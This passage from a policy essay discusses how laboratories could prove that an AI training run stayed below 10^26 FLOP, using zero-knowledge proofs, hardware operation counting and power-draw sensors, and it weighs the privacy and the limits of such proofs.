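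### Showing that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP

The cloud provider's bills would be enough to show that the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP if the laboratory had rented fewer than 40,000 H100s for the 29 days, or about 20,000 if it used 8-bit numbers, because that many chips couldn't have performed 10^26 FLOP even at full speed. But 60,000 chips could have performed at least 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so somebody has to show how much of their capacity the laboratory used.

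Proving that one sealed number is smaller than another is a routine use of zero-knowledge proofs and takes a fraction of a second. Showing that the sealed number is the true count is much harder. Secure chips could count their own operations and sign the total, which the laboratory would then seal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that developers could soon build such counting on existing secure hardware, but that it needs more research before it could withstand determined adversaries.

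If those problems were solved, the authority would learn much less from a proof than from either kind of report:

| | Full report | Banded report | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Below 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost an analyst could infer | About $83 million | $42 million to $139 million | Less than $139 million |
| Chips and timing | H100s, with start and end dates, so about 60,000 chips | The quarter in which the run took place | Nothing beyond the filing date |
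| Customer | Name, owners, payment details and network traces | Name | Name, unless an outside registrar holds it |
| Why officials would believe it | Penalties for false reports | Penalties for false reports | The check itself, if the hardware and the count are sound |

The authority would have to fix its question in advance. If officials could repeat the question of whether the run was below a given figure, changing the figure each time, they could narrow the true value to about a thousandth of the original range with ten well-chosen questions.

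Some operators would want to show that they did no large training, for example because they use their chips only to answer customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the speed of the links between chips, since large training runs need much faster links than answering questions does. Operators could probably do this with existing technology, but it has many drawbacks, and the size at which a run matters keeps falling as methods improve. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a sensor outside the chip that can distinguish training from permitted work by the current the chip draws. The monitor must first learn what permitted work looks like from a recording, so it depends on that recording being genuine.

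### What stays visible and what stays unknown

A proof can hide the contents of a run more easily than its existence. By the earlier estimate, the laboratory's 60,000 chips would need about 84 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. The authority also learns from a filed proof that there was a run to report. If every large customer filed the same certificate each quarter, whether or not it had trained a model, officials couldn't use the filings to tell when a run took place. Only customers that couldn't file a certificate would stand out, and officials would have reason to ask them for details.

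Proving the size of a training run doesn't show that the model is safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same point about any technical rule: even if officials can verify that a run used fewer than a set number of operations, they still need a separate analysis of whether that limit addresses the danger. Proving a test score gives more direct evidence of safety, but only for the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

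The proofs also cover only declared computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes other methods for finding hidden data centres, including whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. It lists six layers of verification and expects the three technical ones to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Even a system built to keep reports from intelligence agencies would therefore probably need their help to find unreported runs, though the one-way tips described earlier would be enough.

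If officials suspect a hazard, they will need the details that the proof withheld. Suppose a sealed test shows only that a model failed on cyberattacks. To learn what went wrong, a safety official has to see the questions, the answers and perhaps the training data. The laboratory can open the relevant part of its sealed records, and the official can confirm that nobody has altered it. But the laboratory has to keep the records until then, and a single saved copy of a large model can take up terabytes. The deletion date therefore limits how far back an investigation can go.

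Somebody also has to decide when officials may order a laboratory to open its records and who may read them. These investigations need the same legal limits as an ordinary report. Otherwise, an intelligence agency could use one to obtain information that the proof doesn't reveal.
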